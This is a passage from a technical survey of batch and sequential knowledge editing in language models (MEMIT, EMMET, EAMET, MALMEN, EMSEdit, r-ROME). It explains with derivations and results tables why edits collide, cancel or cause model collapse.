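On GPT-J, the 10,000 edits took 7.4 hours with MEMIT, 12.3 hours with ROME, 29 minutes with fine-tuning and 98 seconds with an already trained MEND. Finding the z vectors one at a time took about 6.5 hours of MEMIT's time, but this step could run in parallel.

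Meng and colleagues also tested MEMIT on true facts. After they inserted the results of the United States elections of November 2022, GPT-J gave the new answer to every original prompt and to 94% of rewordings. When they inserted 289 facts about which constellation a star belongs to, accuracy rose only from 53% to 86%.

Some relations were harder to edit than others, and every editing method struggled to change an athlete's sport. When Meng and colleagues mixed facts from two relations, in batches of up to 700, the score was close to the average of the scores for each relation alone. They concluded that the variety of facts in a batch makes little difference.

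A later experiment suggests that MEMIT does worse on batches of very similar facts. *Orthogonal Representation Editing* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Llama 3 8B with batches of 100 facts. MEMIT succeeded on 86% of randomly chosen zsRE facts, but on only 71% of facts in French that all followed the pattern "The capital of [country] is [city]". It succeeded on 64% for Chinese and 56% for a batch split evenly between the two languages. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to the shared pattern, but the groups also differ in other ways. For example, models know capitals well, which may make those facts harder to overwrite.

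MEMIT's success depends even more on the model than on the kind of fact. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *EAMET*, repeated the test with 10,000 CounterFact edits on six newer models. They counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's top prediction, and put short random prefixes before the prompts. MEMIT's reliability ranged from 25.0% on Llama 2 7B to 93.8% on Llama 3 8B. All six are dense models, in which every token passes through the same feed-forward blocks. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) points out that researchers have developed and tested editors of this kind almost entirely on dense models rather than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many blocks.

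### EMMET and the exact constraint

MEMIT differs from ROME in its objective and in editing several layers, so the results above cannot show which change mattered. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) separates the two. It describes both editors as preserving the outputs for old keys while memorising new pairs, but ROME memorises the new pairs exactly and MEMIT does so approximately.

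They also built the missing combination, a batch editor with equality constraints, and called it EMMET. It minimises the change in old outputs subject to W′K = V. The derivation follows ROME's, with one vector of Lagrange multipliers per edit, and gives

Δ = R(KᵀC₀⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀC₀⁻¹

With a single edit, EMMET's update is the same as ROME's. EMMET and MEMIT performed almost identically in tests on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B with batches of up to 10,000 edits. On Llama 2 7B, MEMIT was slightly better when both methods edited one layer, and EMMET was slightly better when both spread their edits over several layers.

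Gupta and colleagues had hoped that exact edits would damage the model's other abilities less. They edited Llama 2 7B with batches of 256 facts and tested it on four language tasks, such as judging sentiment and detecting paraphrases. Both editors degraded the model about equally. The researchers argue that a key averaged over random prefixes only approximates the ideal key for a fact, so hitting the target exactly for that key brings no benefit.

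The algebra suggests a simpler reason. MEMIT's update can also take the form

Δ = R(I + KᵀC₀⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀC₀⁻¹

which differs from EMMET's only by the identity matrix I inside the first inverse. In practice, EMMET's inverse was numerically unstable, so Gupta and colleagues added 0.1 × I to it. The version they tested is therefore MEMIT's formula with a tenth of the weight on old facts, and no longer has a strict constraint. This fits their finding that both editors reach the same peak score, but that EMMET needs a larger weight on old facts to get there. In GPT-2 XL, exact equality was not possible at 10,000 edits anyway. Its keys have 6,400 entries, so at most 6,400 of them can be independent, and no matrix can send 10,000 such keys to arbitrary values.

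Spreading the edits across several layers matters mainly for large batches. When MEMIT edited only one layer, it still worked with batches of up to 1,024 edits in GPT-2 XL, 4,096 in GPT-J and 256 in Llama 2 7B. For larger batches, editing several layers helped in the two GPT models but not in Llama 2.

### Why facts about the same subject collide

Suppose a batch contains two edits about Messi, one for "Messi plays for" and one for "Messi was born in". Words after the subject cannot affect its key, so both edits share the same key. Their values differ because one must lead to a club and the other to a city. A matrix returns one output for each input, so a constraint requiring both edits to hold exactly would have no solution.

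Least squares does have a solution, but it is a compromise. If the two residuals are r₁ and r₂, the output for the shared key changes by

½(r₁ + r₂) × 2s/(1 + 2s)

where s is kᵀC₀⁻¹k as before. At best, the model gets the average of the two changes, which may not be enough to produce either answer. With ten facts about Messi, each residual would contribute at most a tenth of its full size.

CounterFact hardly tests this, because it averages only 1.1 records per subject. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (NAACL), Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) therefore built the S2RKE benchmark, which has 22,064 edits for 4,503 subjects, an average of 4.9 each. They tested six editors on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B, comparing edits to one subject with the same number of edits to different subjects, and repeated each test 30 times. When the edits shared a subject, the combined score fell substantially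 for ROME, MEMIT and PMET (a variant of MEMIT that also accounts for attention outputs). It changed little for fine-tuning, MEND and an editor that alters individual neurons, but these generally edited less well to begin with.

Duan and colleagues compared the keys for pairs of MEMIT edits in GPT-J. When both edits had the same subject, the cosine similarity of the keys was close to 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects differed. They describe this as later edits interfering with earlier ones, which fits edits made in sequence. In a batch, however, neither edit comes first, and the formula gives both facts equal weight.

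MEMIT can fail badly when many edits in a batch share a subject. Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, assigned 100 facts either to 100 different people or all to one John Smith. Across four models, MEMIT's reliability in batches of 100 was 99–100% with different people and 27–38% with John Smith. With John Smith, reliability dropped sharply at two facts per batch and was below 50% at ten. Fine-tuning did about equally well on both sets.

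Word order matters, as the explanation predicts. In "The name of the father of John Smith is", the relation comes before the subject and can influence the key. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the average distance between John Smith's keys was zero when his name came first and 10.5 with this wording, compared with about 26 between the keys of different people. Editing success was higher when the keys were further apart.

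MEMIT-Merge, Dong and colleagues' fix, searches for one value that produces all the new answers about a subject. This can work because later layers still receive the relation and can extract different answers from the same vector. In batches where MEMIT's success rate fell to about 50%, MEMIT-Merge stayed above 90%. With 100 facts about John Smith it reached only 51–71%, so there seems to be a limit to how many facts one vector can store.

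### EAMET: matching values to keys

Keys can also interfere when they are merely similar. After a batch update, the output for fact i changes by a mixture of all the residuals in the batch:

Δkᵢ = Σⱼ βᵢⱼ rⱼ

The weights βᵢⱼ depend on C₀ and the keys, and tend to be large for facts whose keys resemble kᵢ. This mixing does little harm if facts with similar keys also have similar residuals, but MEMIT finds each residual separately, so this isn't guaranteed.

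Dai and colleagues' editor, EAMET, adds this condition to the search. It finds the residuals one at a time and penalises each new one if its cosine similarities to the earlier residuals differ from those between the corresponding keys. It then uses MEMIT's least-squares formula. The table compares the reliability of EAMET and MEMIT, in percent, after 10,000 edits.

| Model | CounterFact: MEMIT | EAMET | zsRE: MEMIT | EAMET |
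|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.0 | 89.1 | 76.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 48.0 | 92.9 | 69.2 | 87.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.1 | 89.7 | 57.1 | 87.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 89.2 | 92.4 | 82.9 | 92.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90.1 | 90.5 | 54.1 | 91.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 93.8 | 93.9 | 78.4 | 85.7 |

EAMET's main advantage is that it works on all six models. Where MEMIT already did well on CounterFact, the gain is tiny. EAMET's edits on CounterFact also generalised to only 60–64% of rewordings. With 15,000 edits, EAMET's reliability was 4 to 6 points higher than MEMIT's on the three models tested, but its locality on Falcon was 7 points lower.

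The evidence that mismatched similarities cause the failures is mixed. Comparing edits within one model seems to support it. Dai and colleagues made 200 MEMIT edits to Llama 2 7B and tested them with five-token prefixes added before the prompts. The ten edits with the most mismatch succeeded 46% of the time, and the ten with the least succeeded 94% of the time. Comparing models does not support it, because MEMIT's total mismatch on CounterFact was higher in Qwen2.5 7B than in Llama 2 7B, yet its edits worked far better in Qwen.

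EAMET also helps when several facts share a subject. Among the 10,000 zsRE edits, MEMIT's success declined as the number of facts per subject grew, while EAMET's stayed stable. Identical keys have a cosine similarity of 1, so the penalty pushes their residuals to point in the same direction, which is close to giving the subject one merged value.

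## How does MALMEN merge thousands of edits with a trained network?

MEMIT runs a separate gradient search for every fact, and on GPT-J those searches took most of its running time. Learned editors avoid these searches by training a hypernetwork in advance to turn the fine-tuning gradient for an edit into a better weight change in a single pass. MEND, by Mitchell and colleagues, does this for one edit or a few. MALMEN (MAssive Language Model Editing Network), by Tan and colleagues, keeps MEND's hypernetwork but merges its outputs by least squares, so it can make thousands of edits in one update.

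### How MEND transforms a gradient

For one token, the fine-tuning gradient of a linear layer is gkᵀ, where k is the key and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the value. In the second layer of a GPT-J feed-forward block, this matrix has about 67 million entries. A network that mapped one such matrix to another would be far too large. The vectors k and g contain the same information in only about 20,000 entries.

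MEND's hypernetwork therefore takes k and g and returns altered versions, k̃ and g̃. The weight change for that token is

S = −η g̃k̃ᵀ

where η sets the step size. For any key k′, the layer's output moves by −η(k̃·k′)g̃, so k̃ determines which inputs the edit affects and g̃ determines what happens to them. If the hypernetwork returned k and g unaltered, this would be an ordinary fine-tuning step. Training can improve on that, for example by removing from k̃ whatever most prompts have in common, so that the edit disturbs them less.

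For a batch of edits, MEND computes one change Sⱼ for each token and adds them all up.

### Why adding the changes fails

Adding gradients makes sense in ordinary training, because the gradient from each batch estimates the same quantity, the gradient over all the data. Tan and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not apply to MEND's outputs. Each Sⱼ is a complete change for one token, and after adding them the output for key kᵢ moves by

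Sᵢkᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Sⱼkᵢ

Only the first term is intended. The hypernetwork processes each token separately, so it cannot adjust one change to suit the others in the batch. With thousands of tokens, the unintended terms can outweigh or cancel the first, which Tan and colleagues call the cancellation effect.

Adding together shifts computed separately for each edit can weaken or erase the edits, even in a layer with two inputs and one output. Suppose one edit has the key (1, 0) and needs the output to rise by 1, while another has the key (1, 1) and needs it to fall by 1. The smallest weight shift that changes the output by d for a key k is dkᵀ/‖k‖², so the two shifts are (1, 0) and (−0.5, −0.5). Each works on its own, but their sum, (0.5, −0.5), raises the output by 0.5 instead of 1 for the first key and leaves it unchanged for the second.

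Li, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *EMSEdit*, used MEND to insert 16,384 zsRE facts at once. On GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, reliability, generalisation and locality were all 0.02% or lower, so the models no longer answered even unrelated questions. Gemma 2 9B did somewhat better, with 23.6% reliability.

MEND's poor record with batches is partly due to how it was trained. Tan and colleagues point out that the version in the MEMIT comparison was trained to make single edits. They also gave locality less weight in training than Mitchell and colleagues had. With 125 edits to a small model, this raised edit success from 67% to 91% but increased the loss of accuracy on other questions from 1.2 to 4.0 points. Better training still could not make summing work for thousands of edits.

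### One shift for the whole batch

MALMEN uses each Sⱼ only to work out how the output for its own key should change:

dⱼ = Sⱼkⱼ = −η(k̃ⱼ·kⱼ)g̃ⱼ

Let the columns of U be the keys of all the tokens in the batch (an edit can contribute several), and the columns of D the wanted changes. MALMEN then looks for a single shift S that comes close to all of these changes at once:

minimise ‖SU − D‖² + λ‖S‖²

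This is the ridge problem from the first section, with U in place of K, and its solution is

S = DUᵀ(UUᵀ + λI)⁻¹

In the example, U has the columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), and D = (1, −1). This gives DUᵀ = (0, −1) and UUᵀ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]. With λ = 1, the matrix to invert is [[3, 1], [1, 2]], and S is (0.2, −0.6).

| Method | Shift S | Change for key (1, 0) | Change for key (1, 1) | ‖S‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
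| Wanted | – | 1 | −1 | – |
| Sum of separate shifts | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Least squares, λ = 0 | (1, −2) | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| Least squares, λ = 1 | (0.2, −0.6) | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

With λ = 0 both edits succeed exactly, but the shift is so large that the output for a third key, (0, 1), would fall by 2. With λ = 1 both outputs change in the right direction, but by too little. In this example, the λ = 1 shift is also smaller than the sum of the separate shifts and has a lower total squared error (1.0 against 1.25). MALMEN learns a value of λ for each edited layer during training.

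Tan and colleagues tested how much this helps in GPT-2 by measuring the gap between the wanted and actual changes, as a fraction of the wanted change. The gap grew with the number of edits for both methods, but was about a thousand times smaller with least squares than with summing.

MALMEN's penalty is the same in all directions, unlike MEMIT's, which is weighted by the matrix C₀, so protection for other facts has to come mostly from what MALMEN's hypernetwork learns.

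MALMEN edits the second linear layer in the last six blocks. It also takes its keys from the tokens where the model outputs the answer, whereas MEMIT takes them from the subject's last token. The model has read the whole question before it outputs the answer, so two facts about Messi should have different keys, and MALMEN should largely avoid MEMIT's problem with facts that share a subject.

MALMEN computes the shifts for all six layers from the unedited model's keys. Changing the lower layers then alters the keys that reach the upper ones, so the upper shifts no longer fit exactly. MEMIT reruns the model after each layer to account for this, but MALMEN does not. Tan and colleagues note that fine-tuning has the same mismatch, and that editing more layers usually helps both fine-tuning and MALMEN anyway.

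### Training the hypernetwork

Each training example consists of an edit, one rewording of its question and one unrelated question. Tan and colleagues apply a batch of edits to the original model and compute the loss

L = −log p′(new answer | rewording) + c · KL(p ‖ p′)

where p and p′ are the model's predictions before and after editing. The KL divergence is taken on the unrelated question, and c sets its weight (they use 1). They then adjust the hypernetwork and the values of λ to lower L, leaving the language model's own weights frozen.

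The first term trains the editor on rewordings, which ROME and MEMIT never use. This is an advantage, but it also means that MALMEN's generalisation on zsRE is tested with the same kind of rewordings it was trained on.

Memory is the main obstacle to training on large batches. Ordinary back-propagation keeps every intermediate result in the hypernetwork, for every token and every edited layer, until the loss is known. To avoid this, Tan and colleagues first run the hypernetwork without keeping its intermediate results, solve for S and edit the model. They then pass the rewordings and unrelated questions through the edited model a few at a time, adding up the gradient G of the loss with respect to each edited matrix. G is the same size as that matrix, however many edits there are.

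Because S depends on D through the formula above, the chain rule turns G into the gradient for the wanted changes:

∂L/∂D = G(UUᵀ + λI)⁻¹U

Each column of this matrix belongs to one token, so Tan and colleagues can rerun the hypernetwork on a few tokens at a time and back-propagate each column through it. This gives the same result as ordinary back-propagation. On GPT-2, memory use grew slowly up to 8,192 edits, while the version that didn't split up the tokens soon ran out of memory.

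### Results from 2023

Tan and colleagues used MALMEN to make up to 16,384 zsRE edits to GPT-J in one update. On a single GPU this took 12.25 hours, including training the hypernetwork, compared with 33.75 hours for MEMIT. With 8,192 edits, MALMEN's reliability was 99.7%, its generalisation 92.8% and its locality 25.1%. It could make over a hundred times as many edits as MEND at a similar quality, even though Tan and colleagues had also trained MEND for batch editing.

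MALMEN's locality of 25.1% is the edited model's accuracy on unrelated questions, so it needs to be compared with the unedited model's accuracy on the same questions. In Meng and colleagues' zsRE test, the unedited model scored 27.0%. If the questions in the two tests were about equally hard, MALMEN's edits lowered accuracy by about two points.

The reliability and generalisation scores are lenient because Tan and colleagues counted correct tokens rather than whole answers, so a wrong answer can still score highly if most of its tokens are right. In one failure they list for T5-XL, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, an edit concerned the film *Camera Buff*. The edited model correctly named its actor Jerzy Stuhr when asked the original question but answered "Jeremia Stuhr" when the question was reworded. The model also garbled answers to unrelated questions, changing New York City to "San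 York City" and AC/DC to "Michael/DC".

Tan and colleagues tested which parts of the design matter by removing them one at a time and applying 512 edits. They used GPT-2 on zsRE and BERT-base on FEVER, a set of claims to classify as true or false. On FEVER the edits reverse the model's classifications, so a score near 50% is no better than guessing.

| Version | BERT-base: reliability | generalisation | locality | GPT-2: reliability | generalisation | locality |
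|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MALMEN | 93.0 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 99.7 | 96.1 | 16.5 |
| Shifts added up | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.9 | 52.2 | 50.7 | 17.0 |
| No penalty (λ = 0) | failed | failed | failed | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| First linear layer edited | 50.3 | 50.3 | 51.0 | 97.7 | 89.1 | 15.8 |
| All tokens used | 97.0 | 90.0 | 90.3 | 99.2 | 94.0 | 16.6 |

Replacing the sum with least squares nearly doubled reliability on GPT-2. The penalty is necessary here because 512 edits supply too few keys for the inverse to exist without it. Using every token in the edit, rather than only those that output the answer, helped on BERT-base but hurt in large batches. With 8,192 edits to GPT-J, it lowered reliability from 99.7% to 94.0% and generalisation from 92.8% to 85.5%, and increased the time from 4.4 to 7.2 hours. The extra tokens probably hurt because one matrix then has to fit many more keys.

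### A stricter test

In *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation*, Wan, Lao and colleagues (2025) compared MALMEN and MEMIT with their own editor. They used a harder version of zsRE that has only one fact per subject, leaves out facts the model already knew, and uses rewordings written by a language model. They scored answers both under teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer, and with the model writing its answers freely.

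Wan and colleagues also changed the measure of locality, counting how many answers to unrelated questions stayed the same after editing, whether right or wrong. Accuracy can miss such changes. If a model is right on under 30% of unrelated questions, editing could change every wrong answer to another wrong answer without lowering accuracy. The table gives their results for 10,000 edits, in percent, with the teacher-forced score first and the free score second.

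| Model and editor | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, MEMIT | 81.2 / 65.9 | 59.8 / 35.7 | 53.4 / 7.1 |
| Phi-2, MALMEN | 85.9 / 71.8 | 68.7 / 41.5 | 80.8 / 18.2 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 94.2 / 88.1 | 78.6 / 62.5 | 71.9 / 20.3 |
| GPT-J, MALMEN | 98.5 / 96.8 | 79.1 / 59.4 | 81.4 / 16.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 88.3 / 75.7 | 71.9 / 50.9 | 54.9 / 10.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, MALMEN | 94.7 / 87.2 | 80.9 / 58.0 | 85.9 / 44.7 |

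MALMEN beats MEMIT on reliability for all three models and in most other comparisons. Its weak point is generalisation, which falls as batches grow. On GPT-J under teacher forcing, generalisation fell from 93.3% with 1,024 edits to 79.1% with 10,000, while reliability fell only from 100% to 98.5%.

GPT-J kept only about one in six of its answers after MALMEN's edits, as measured by free locality. This score may overstate the damage, because the measure is strict and a correct answer in slightly different words presumably counts as changed.

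With 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MALMEN had almost perfect reliability but did much worse than MEMIT on teacher-forced generalisation (26.4% against 54.4%) and locality (21.6% against 49.4%). Tan and colleagues had tested MALMEN only on zsRE and FEVER, so their results did not show this weakness.

Wan and colleagues also found that MALMEN did less damage than MEMIT to Phi-2's other abilities. After 10,000 zsRE edits, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, fell from 57.0% to 54.0% with MALMEN and to 45.2% with MEMIT. Accuracy at judging whether film reviews are positive fell from 89.6% to 88.5% with MALMEN and to 53.6% with MEMIT, which is close to guessing. MALMEN's edits raised the score on school mathematics problems from 42.8% to 48.6%. New facts are unlikely to have improved the model's arithmetic, so some of these scores may depend partly on how the model formats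 its answers.

### Less training data and a second step

MALMEN must train on many example edits before it can make real ones. The zsRE training set that Tan and colleagues used has 244,173 records. Someone who wants to correct a model on a specialised subject may not have a comparable dataset.

Li and colleagues found that MALMEN does badly when training data is scarce. Each training step uses as many new examples as there are edits in the batch, so large batches use up the data quickly. In their experiment with batches of 4,096 zsRE facts, the full training data lasted only 39 steps, and MALMEN performed best only at the end. With batches of 16,384, the same data would last about ten steps. This shortage of data may be why Li and colleagues measured much lower scores for MALMEN than Tan and colleagues did.

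The editor EMSEdit uses each example more fully by editing in two steps. It computes the gradient, transforms it with the hypernetwork and applies the resulting shift. Then it computes a new gradient on the partly edited model and repeats the process, much as ordinary training takes several steps on the same data. In the 4,096-edit experiment, EMSEdit performed better after one training step than MALMEN after all 39.

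EMSEdit also replaces the KL term in the loss with a penalty on the squared size of the weight changes, so its training needs no unrelated questions. The KL term requires running both the original and the edited model, and accounted for 29% of training time in batch editing. The table compares the two editors' scores, in percent, on 16,384 zsRE edits and 8,192 CounterFact edits.

| Benchmark and model | MALMEN: reliability | generalisation | locality | EMSEdit: reliability | generalisation | locality |
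|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, GPT-J | 46.1 | 44.1 | 27.3 | 82.7 | 72.7 | 25.8 |
| zsRE, Llama 3 8B | 69.3 | 66.6 | 45.5 | 84.2 | 80.9 | 49.4 |
| zsRE, Gemma 2 9B | 78.8 | 71.9 | 42.2 | 96.6 | 90.3 | 39.3 |
| CounterFact, GPT-J | 66.9 | 29.6 | 75.9 | 99.8 | 50.1 | 61.4 |
| CounterFact, Llama 3 8B | 51.1 | 29.6 | 78.4 | 98.0 | 60.4 | 57.8 |
| CounterFact, Gemma 2 9B | 94.6 | 58.9 | 62.5 | 99.1 | 73.2 | 50.0 |

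EMSEdit inserts far more of the facts, but on CounterFact it loses 12 to 21 points of locality. Locality barely drops on zsRE, as expected, because its unrelated questions are easier. Li and colleagues saw a similar drop when they gave MALMEN a second step and kept its KL term, so EMSEdit's lack of that term may not be the cause. They attributed the drop to overfitting to the new facts. Two-step MALMEN also performed about as well as EMSEdit overall, so most of the improvement seems to come from the second step.

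More steps can improve reliability further. With 8,192 zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B, it rose from 70.2% after one step to 85.9% after two and 94.6% after four, without reducing locality. Li and colleagues used two steps because four nearly doubled the training time again.

### Limits that remain

The hypernetwork learns from the keys and gradients of the original model, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that such networks tend to overfit to that state. Each batch of edits changes the weights, so the hypernetwork no longer matches the model and needs retraining after a few updates. Tan and colleagues focused on large batches rather than sequences because each round of training then covers more edits. RLEdit, a later method, trains the hypernetwork on sequences of edits instead.

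Tan and colleagues also admit that MALMEN's edits do not carry over to reversed questions. For example, using MALMEN to teach a model that the capital of France is Paris does not also teach it to answer "Of what country is Paris the capital?" Their definition of equivalent questions includes reversed ones, so this is a failure of generalisation that the 92.8% does not reflect.

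## Why do edited models break down when edits follow one another?

MALMEN's hypernetwork stops matching the model after a few updates, but editors without a hypernetwork also fail over long sequences of edits. ROME and MEMIT compute each edit from the model's current weights, yet a series of their edits can still ruin the model. It can forget earlier edits or lose abilities unrelated to the edited facts. Researchers call it collapse when the model loses so much ability that it fails even on unrelated tasks.

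### Forgetting and loss of ability are separate failures

Lin, Beigi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Dual Facets*, measured both failures in the same models. They made 100 zsRE edits to Llama 2 7B in sequence and measured reliability, which is how well the model recalled the latest edit and all the edits so far. They also ran eight benchmarks on subjects such as common sense, mathematics, code and reading. The table gives reliability and the average benchmark score, in percent. The unedited model's average benchmark score was 32.7%.

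| Editor | Edits made | Latest edit | All edits so far | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 10 | 86.8 | 79.3 | 23.8 |
| MEND | 100 | 13.6 | 0 | 3.2 |
| ROME | 10 | 93.0 | 66.7 | 32.6 |
| ROME | 20 | 90.3 | 53.3 | 26.8 |
| ROME | 100 | 93.3 | 52.3 | 18.3 |
| MEMIT | 10 | 86.4 | 87.0 | 32.6 |
| MEMIT | 20 | 88.3 | 22.4 | 20.3 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 87.7 | 0.07 | 3.1 |
| GRACE | 100 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 32.7 |

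A model can lose its edits before its general abilities, or the other way round. After ten ROME edits, the model had lost roughly a third of them, but its benchmark scores had not changed. After ten MEND edits instead, it still produced most of the new facts but could no longer write working code.

After 100 MEMIT edits, the model still gave the answer from the most recent edit 88% of the time, but it had lost nearly all the earlier edits. It also scored below 2% on every benchmark except MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns about 25%. Testing each edit only immediately after making it would have missed both failures. GRACE, which does not change the model's weights, avoided them, but its edits carried over to only 30% of rewordings.

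### Gradual decline, then sudden collapse

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) studied longer sequences of edits in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*. They edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact at a time, using four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact facts and never editing the same subject twice. Along the way, they tested the models on earlier edits and on four language tasks, including judging sentiment and detecting paraphrases.

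With ROME, almost every new edit succeeded until a turning point, which came after between 100 and 1,000 edits. Before that point, the model gradually forgot earlier edits, did worse on the language tasks and made more mistakes about neighbouring subjects. At the turning point, it abruptly lost most of the earlier edits and failed all four tasks, and new edits began to fail too.

MEMIT lasted longer than ROME. When Gupta and colleagues applied it to GPT-J for 2,000 edits, again one at a time, the model collapsed after about 1,400. Before then, it forgot only about a third as many edits as with ROME and kept its scores on the language tasks. GPT-2 XL was less robust and lost the ability to detect paraphrases long before it collapsed. These counts do not transfer to other models, since Lin and colleagues' Llama 2 was useless after 100 MEMIT edits.

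Models fine-tuned with a cap on the size of each change declined steadily rather than collapsing suddenly, but they kept only a handful of earlier edits at any time. Limiting the size of the changes may therefore prevent sudden collapse without preventing forgetting.

### Disabling edits

Gupta and colleagues then took the facts that ROME had been editing when the models collapsed, and edited each one into a fresh copy of the model. That single edit broke the model. These "disabling edits" moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit, on average. The fact at MEMIT's turning point did no comparable harm to a fresh model, so MEMIT had no disabling edits. ROME's sudden collapses therefore came from single disabling edits rather than accumulated damage, and a longer sequence was just more likely to include one.

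The cause was the mixture of two kinds of key in ROME's code, which Gupta and colleagues corrected in r-ROME. Writing k for the key averaged over random prefixes and k₀ for the key from the bare prompt, the original code computed

Δ = (v − Wk₀)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk₀)

With a single key throughout, the denominator is kᵀC⁻¹k, which is always positive. With two different keys it can come close to zero, and dividing by it then produces an enormous update. The two-input layer from the ROME section shows how. It has W equal to the identity, C = diag(4, 1), k = (1, 1) and v = (1, 3). Suppose that the bare prompt gives k₀ = (1, −0.2), which is deliberately far from k. Then:

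- (C⁻¹k)ᵀk₀ = 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05
- v − Wk₀ = (0, 3.2)
- Δ = (0, 64)(0.25, 1) = [[0, 0], [16, 64]]

The edited matrix still sends k₀ to (1, 3), so the edit counts as a success. But the nonzero entries of the update are 40 times as large as those of the correct update, [[0, 0], [0.4, 1.6]], and the outputs for all other keys shift accordingly.

r-ROME uses the averaged key everywhere. A variant, p-ROME, uses the bare key everywhere, and both made the updates orders of magnitude smaller. The table shows the results for 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, in percent.

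| Version | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| r-ROME, model reset after each edit | 99.7 | 99.1 | 80.6 |
| Original ROME, in sequence | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 |
| r-ROME, in sequence | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 |
| p-ROME, in sequence | 99.9 | 94.1 | 52.6 |

r-ROME removed the sudden collapses and kept most of the edits. It did not make the edits precise, because locality fell by 21 points over the sequence, and on this benchmark a model that guessed would score about 50%. Gupta and colleagues describe the result as sequential editing without loss of performance, but they acknowledge among their limitations that the updates keep growing and that scores on other tasks still decline.

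They also found that disabling edits occurred only with CounterFact facts, never with zsRE. They listed differences between the two datasets that might explain this, such as CounterFact's false answers and shorter targets, but did not test them. If the pattern also holds for Llama 2, something else must have caused the damage that Lin and colleagues measured, since all their edits came from zsRE.

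### Damage to general benchmarks

Several groups tested edited models' general abilities at about the same time. According to *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), Gu and colleagues (2024) found that improving a model's factual accuracy often harms its reasoning and question answering. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) give more detailed results in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*. They edited models one fact at a time and ran four main benchmarks: MMLU, school mathematics, common-sense questions and a set of hard reasoning tasks. The table gives MMLU scores, in percent, for ROME, MEMIT and MEMIT's variant PMET.

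| Edits | Llama 2 7B: ROME | MEMIT | PMET | Mistral 7B: ROME | MEMIT | PMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 62.3 | 62.3 | 62.3 |
| 20 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 61.5 | 62.5 | 0 |
| 50 | 27.0 | 45.7 | 45.9 | 38.6 | 62.1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 44.3 | 45.9 | 0 | 24.6 | 0 |
| 500 | – | 0 | 45.6 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | – | 0 | 45.7 | – | 0 | 0 |

A model that scores zero is doing worse than guessing, so it has stopped giving usable answers. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models replied to every prompt with nothing or with random characters, which Li and colleagues call the muting effect.

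A single arithmetic problem illustrates the decline. A program has 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in the second and 30% fewer in the third than in the second, for a total of 366. Unedited Llama 2 7B solved this. After 50 ROME edits it still wrote sensible sentences but answered 9, and after 100 it produced only a string of fours. With MEMIT, it answered 306 after 50 edits and 126 after 100.

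PMET's effect varied widely between models. The method did no visible harm to Llama 2 over 1,000 edits, but it ruined Mistral within 20 and GPT-2 XL within 50. Li and colleagues also found that models trained to follow instructions tended to decline more slowly. Among the Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, larger ones withstood ROME better, but size made no clear difference with MEMIT.

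Li and colleagues' results for GRACE and MEND contradict those of Lin and colleagues, although both groups edited Llama 2 7B. Li and colleagues found that GRACE reduced scores on every benchmark to zero by 100 edits, while MEND did no harm in 1,000. Lin and colleagues found that GRACE did no harm and MEND ruined the model. Different settings may explain the GRACE results. GRACE applies a stored edit whenever an input is close enough to the stored key, and Lin and colleagues used a strict threshold. They report that a looser one improves generalisation but damages other abilities. Li and colleagues' version of MEND may have done no harm because it barely changed the model. Their tables give scores only for general ability, so they don't show whether the edits worked.

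### Most single edits do little harm

In *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026) made one CounterFact edit to GPT-2 XL or GPT-J, reverted it, and reset the model before the next fact. They found that edits with ROME and MEMIT leave a model stable in most cases, and that a further edit can usually undo them. These results only seem to disagree with the findings above, because no model in their tests ever held more than two updates.

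Caddeo and colleagues measured stability by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. A typical ROME edit to GPT-2 XL raised perplexity by less than 0.01%, but the worst single edit multiplied it by about 80,000. In 0.4% of cases it rose above 1,000, which they count as collapse. They saw no collapses with MEMIT.

These results are more consistent with the sequential ones than they seem. If each ROME edit independently had a 0.4% chance of breaking the model, the first collapse would come after 250 edits on average, and only about 2% of models would survive 1,000 edits. Gupta and colleagues' turning points fall between 100 and 1,000 edits, about where this rate would put them. The rare failures also look like disabling edits. Caddeo and colleagues say they applied the original ROME method unchanged, so the mismatched keys may be responsible here too.

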